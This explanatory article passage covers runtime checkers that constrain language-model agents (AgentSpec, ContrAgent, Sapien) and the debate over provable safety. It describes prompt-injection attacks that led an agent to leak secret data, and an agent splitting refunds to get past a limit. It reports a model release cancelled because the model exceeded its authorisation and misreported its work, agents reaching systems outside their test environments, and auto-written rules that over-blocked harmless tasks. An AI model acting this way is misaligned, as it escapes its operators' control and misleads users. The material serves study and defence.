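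Leahy and colleagues would like a system that learns after deployment to work out how far the changes have weakened its original verification and to warn its users. They suggest that it might also rerun its own tests, although somebody would then have to verify the component that reruns them. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose leaving more of this to designers and regulators, who would approve a system for a few uses and places and revise the list as evidence arrived, much as regulators first approve a drug for limited use. The delivery drone might begin in the suburbs. If it keeps learning there, evidence from its early deliveries becomes less relevant to later ones. Measurements of how quickly it can brake remain useful for longer, until someone fits a heavier battery or sends it out in stronger winds.

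## Language-model agents and written limits on what they may do

A language-model agent is another complex controller that nobody can verify, and engineers again put a checker between it and the systems it acts on. A large language model is a neural network trained to produce text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it tools, such as functions that search a database, send an email or pay a refund. The model writes a tool call, and the program runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

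The company running the agent usually states its limits in ordinary prose, which the model may misinterpret or fail to follow. A checker examines each tool call before the program runs it. Unlike a Simplex design, the checker often has no basic controller to switch to, so it refuses the call and lets the model try something else.

### A rule on each tool call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such rules. One of their examples concerns an agent that can transfer money:

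```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient is not a family member, the agent must wait for the user to confirm the transfer. Other rules can stop the agent, make it take a fixed action, or prompt the model to reconsider, although this last option leaves the decision to the model, which the rule was meant to restrain.

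Most of the work is in writing the function *is_to_family_member*. If it only compares names and the user has a son called Bob, the agent can pay any other Bob without asking.

Wang and colleagues tried their rules on three kinds of agent. They wrote one set by hand and had OpenAI's o1, a model that newer ones have since overtaken, write another:

| Agent | Test | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
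|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 risky requests | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Stopped 87% of risky code |
| Does household tasks | Ten kinds of hazard | Stopped every hazardous task | Stopped 71% or 96% |
| Drives a car | Eight law-breaking scenarios | Prevented all eight | Prevented five |

The paper claims that the hand-written rules caught over 90% of unsafe code, but they flagged 333 of 422 programs, which is 79%. The higher figure seems to leave out 58 programs that did not contain the flaw the request had asked for. The researchers also acted as the user and let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless, so about one warning in six was a false alarm.

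The household agent completed 54.3% of its safe tasks with the rules and 58.6% without them. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, which makes the perfect score on hazards less impressive. One rule, which forbids pouring liquid onto anything not listed as safe to wet, stopped 96 hazardous tasks by itself.

The model's own version of that rule banned all pouring, so the agent could not water a houseplant. The table gives two figures for o1's household rules because Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped 95.56% of hazardous tasks, but also report a recall of 70.96%, and recall normally means the share of hazardous tasks stopped.

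### Rules about earlier calls

Whether a call is acceptable often depends on what the agent has already done. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which checks temporal-logic rules on the sequence of calls. For example, an agent must check the refund policy before it pays a refund:

$$(\neg\mathit{refund}\ U\ \mathit{policy\_check})\ \vee\ \Box\,\neg\mathit{refund}$$

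The part after ∨ ("or") allows runs in which the agent never checks the policy and never pays a refund. Without it, "until" would require the check to happen eventually. A language model drafts the rules, the system translates them back into English, and people inspect them.

The main test covered seven kinds of customer service, including a bank and a hotel, with 40 tasks each. The written procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others:

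| How the agent received the procedure | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
| As prose in its instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Through a second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| Through ContrAgent's rules | 90% | 98% |

Giving the agent its procedures as prose made it refuse too often. When a prose procedure had ten or more conditions, the agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks.

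These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the benchmark supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions, which is much easier to formalise than a company's handbook. When Xiao and colleagues applied the rules to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, the rules caught 75% overall, but only 55% of those by the model used in the main test. The researchers attribute the misses to violations that no rule covered. False alarms were rare, below 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models. Two of the three researchers work for the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

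### Three refunds of $200

Suppose an online shop lets its service agent refund up to $200 without human approval. An engineer might write

$$\Box\,(\mathit{refund} \wedge \mathit{amount} > 200 \rightarrow \mathit{approved})$$

Suppose a customer wants $600 back on one order, and the agent issues three $200 refunds. Each call satisfies the rule, but the shop has refunded $600 without anyone approving it. An agent can do this without intending to evade the rule, since trying a smaller amount is a natural next step if the checker rejects a $600 refund and returns an error stating the $200 limit.

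Xiao and colleagues' example rule has the same gap. It requires an approval and then limits each refund to $42, so the agent could make any number of $42 refunds after a single approval.

The repaired rule looks at the order's history. If $R_o$ is the total that the agent has already refunded on order *o* without approval, and *a* is the amount it now proposes, then

$$\Box\,\bigl(\mathit{refund}(o,a) \wedge R_o + a > 200 \rightarrow \mathit{approved}(o,a)\bigr)$$

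| Proposed refund | Already refunded | Total if paid | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $200 | $0 | $200 | Allows | Allows |
| Second $200 | $200 | $400 | Allows | Requires approval |

A third attempt would be refused, as the second was. AgentSpec could enforce this rule, because its checks are functions that can read the whole run. The approval must come from an employee, though, since the user in this conversation is the customer. ContrAgent's published list of conditions includes the number of calls and the amount in the current call, but no running total of amounts. Limiting the agent to one refund per conversation would be a poor substitute, because a customer with two broken $20 mugs would get only one refund.

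The rule also depends on where $R_o$ comes from. ContrAgent's counters cover a single session, so a total kept the same way would reset to zero when the customer came back the next day. The checker should read the shop's own records instead. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes such a check, which reads an order's payment history and blocks refunds to cards the customer did not use for the purchase. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a monitor's value depends as much on what the log records as on what the rule language can express.

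Even with accurate records, two copies of the agent can together exceed a refund limit if they serve the same customer at the same time, one by chat and one by email. Both can read a total of $0 in earlier refunds, then each pay $200. Remote Agent's deadlock came from the same sort of gap between checking and acting, and the same remedy applies here. Putting the check and the payment in a critical section prevents any other refund from happening between them.

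An agent might also get round the limit by issuing vouchers or price adjustments, or by splitting the money between several orders. The engineer can count these towards the total, but with each addition, more honest customers will need approval. Someone who returns three faulty items costing $70 each already needs approval for the third refund. That approval is appropriate if the limit is meant to cap the shop's losses, but a waste of time if it is meant to bring large decisions to a manager's attention. The original sentence is unclear about which the shop intended.

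Engineers can estimate the effect of changing a limit by replaying old requests under the new one. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a simulated refund agent that proposed 847 actions. The checker denied 312 of them and sent 112 to a person. Raising the refund limit from $500 to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of the denied actions, but the counts do not show how many of those 89 refunds the customers deserved.

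### "Do not mislead the customer"

*trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight prose rules for a refund agent. One is to refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised, which a program can test by comparing two numbers. Another is to tell the customer only what the agent's observations support, which is harder to test, even though it requires less than "do not mislead the customer".

Suppose a customer's headphones arrive broken, and the policy entitles her to either her money back or store credit. One agent explains both options, and she chooses store credit. Another says only, "We can offer you store credit," and she accepts because she thinks there is no alternative. Both agents look up the order, read the policy and issue the credit, so their tool calls and the results are identical:

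$$\mathit{calls}(A) = \mathit{calls}(B)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathit{verdict}(A) = \mathit{verdict}(B)$$

No condition on tool calls can permit the first conversation and forbid the second. Checking the agent's statements against the records would not help either, because the second agent's statements were true.

Engineers can turn part of the aim into a procedure. The shop's software could display both options itself and refuse to issue credit until it has done so:

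$$\Box\,(\mathit{issue\_credit} \rightarrow \mathit{options\_shown})$$

The agent can still add that refunds tend to take months. ContrAgent can also search the model's messages for fixed patterns, for example to detect "your refund has been paid" when no payment has gone through, but it would need another pattern to detect "the money is on its way".

Many business rules don't have this problem. *PROBE* (2026) uses 20 policies for an airline booking agent, and fixed conditions on the calls, replies and database are enough to check 16 of them. Checks on the other four, which include a ban on disclosing internal pricing, relied partly on a language model's judgement during training.

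Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also let rules in *Sapien*, a Google system, depend on a second model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. They describe this as a best effort. The second model can be wrong, so engineers have to measure its error rate.

### What engineers can prove and what they have to measure

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, guarantee that an action their rules forbid will never run, provided that every relevant action passes through the checker and the checker's information about events is accurate. Both conditions concern the ordinary software around the model, so engineers can review, test or even prove them without understanding the model. Klein's filter in front of a file system works in the same way. The conditions can still fail, for example if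 an agent's code bypasses the checker by opening its own network connection.

| Claim | How engineers can support it |
|---|---|
| The rules do not contradict each other | Proof |
| The checker's code matches the formal rules | Proof |
| Every call passes through the checker | Proof or review of the surrounding software |
| The formal rules mean what the prose means | Human judgement |
| The agent completes the tasks it should | Measurement |
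| The agent uses its permitted actions well | Measurement |

ContrAgent tests whether all its rules can hold together and reports the smallest conflicting groups. It does not test realizability, meaning whether the agent can follow the rules whatever others do. For example, "pay every eligible refund before the conversation ends" and "pay no refund without a manager's approval" would pass because a manager could approve each refund in time, but the agent cannot make the manager answer.

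*interwhen* (2026) verifies the checker's code against a formal specification. A language model writes the specification from a shop's refund policy, then writes the checker and a machine-checked proof that it matches the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the policy, so if the model misread the policy, the checker will contain the same mistake.

An experiment by Palumbo and colleagues shows the difference between a proof and a measurement. They instructed an agent in prose not to send secret data outside the organisation, and a malicious document caused it to do so in all five trials. With formal rules in place, the attack never succeeded in five trials. That result alone is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack success rate of up to 45%. The better reason for confidence is that the rule forbids the action and the checker enforces the rule.

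But the effect of the rules on task completion had to be measured. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in emails and other documents, one set of rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. On airline customer service, a different set raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, apparently because the agent was told why a call was refused and corrected itself.

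A checker that only refuses calls cannot make an agent do its job. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that if a malicious document persuades an agent to stop working, Sapien does nothing, because the agent makes no forbidden call. ContrAgent can also require a confirmation message after every refund, remind the agent if the message is still missing at the end of the session, and record a failure if the agent never sends it. This works because a session ends. A checker could not record the same kind of failure for a robot with no delivery deadline, because the robot may still deliver its parcel later.

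### Staying within authorised scope

A shop can write its refund rules once for all customers, but a general-purpose assistant needs different limits for every request. Sending money is appropriate when the user asks for a refund to a friend, and theft when the user asks for a summary of their inbox. The requirement itself is short:

$$\Box\,(\mathit{call} \rightarrow \mathit{authorised})$$

The difficulty is that somebody has to define "authorised" for each task, and users rarely think of a request as a specification.

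Sapien has a language model write the rules from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads anything from outside. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent may pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's transactions. Tiffany and colleagues assumed an attacker in full control of the agent and calculated that the rules excluded 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, and 62–85% on a benchmark with longer tasks. When there was no attacker, agents completed almost as many tasks with the rules as without them. A vague request such as "sort out my finances" still produces loose rules, which might authorise nearly anything.

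In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex work with little human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new date.

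These reports don't include failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short. But they show that a requirement written in prose and checked by testing was enough to stop a release. In other incidents that year, OpenAI's agents had reached systems outside their test environments, and in September the company paused tool use by its most capable models.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved in one respect, being less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain finds it difficult to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle never exceeds its authority. A checker can refuse calls outside the permitted set, but it cannot determine whether the user would have wanted the agent to persist with permitted calls.

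Some of the inaccurate reports are easier to deal with. A program can log every tool call and show the user the log, so the user doesn't have to trust the model's account of which calls it made. But the log won't show whether the model described the results fairly.

### The dispute over provable safety

All these guarantees concern an agent's calls, but some researchers hope to prove much more about AI systems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software with random inputs, criticises several such proposals in his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. As he describes it, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that developers write a model of the world and a safety specification, and that a verifier prove the AI system meets the specification in that world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal would require machines that synthesise DNA to prove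 that each sequence is safe for humans.

A good reason to want proofs is that a capable system might behave differently once it recognises a test. A proof about what the system's environment allows holds whatever the system tries to do. Engineers could even accept proofs written by an AI they do not trust, provided a separate program checks them.

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one of a range of safety methods, but he thinks many papers overstate what it can do. He argues that nobody can usefully reason about a model's weights. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, many times more than any network in the 2026 verification competition. He adds that a proof does not apply to the real program if it treats the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact. The objection about weights is strong against proofs about the model itself, but it does not affect AgentSpec or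 ContrAgent, which never examine the weights.

He also argues that a proof based on a model of the world only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. For synthetic DNA, that would mean knowing what any sequence could do in a human body, which biologists are far from knowing. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. How much this matters for a checker depends on what its rules mention. Checking the refund rule requires only the shop's payment records, which the shop controls, but checking a rule against harming the customer would require a model of the customer's life.

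Proponents can answer that the model of the world need not be exact as long as it overestimates danger. Engineers do this when they assume a drone brakes badly. But that caution left the drone with almost nowhere to fly, and a cautious enough model of the human body might rule out all new DNA.

Another proposal is to use AI to write verified software instead of building general-purpose agents. Hatfield-Dodds supports writing such software but doubts that it can replace those agents. He expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks and points out that anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. A checker could inspect those actions too, but only if the person using the tool this way chose to install one.
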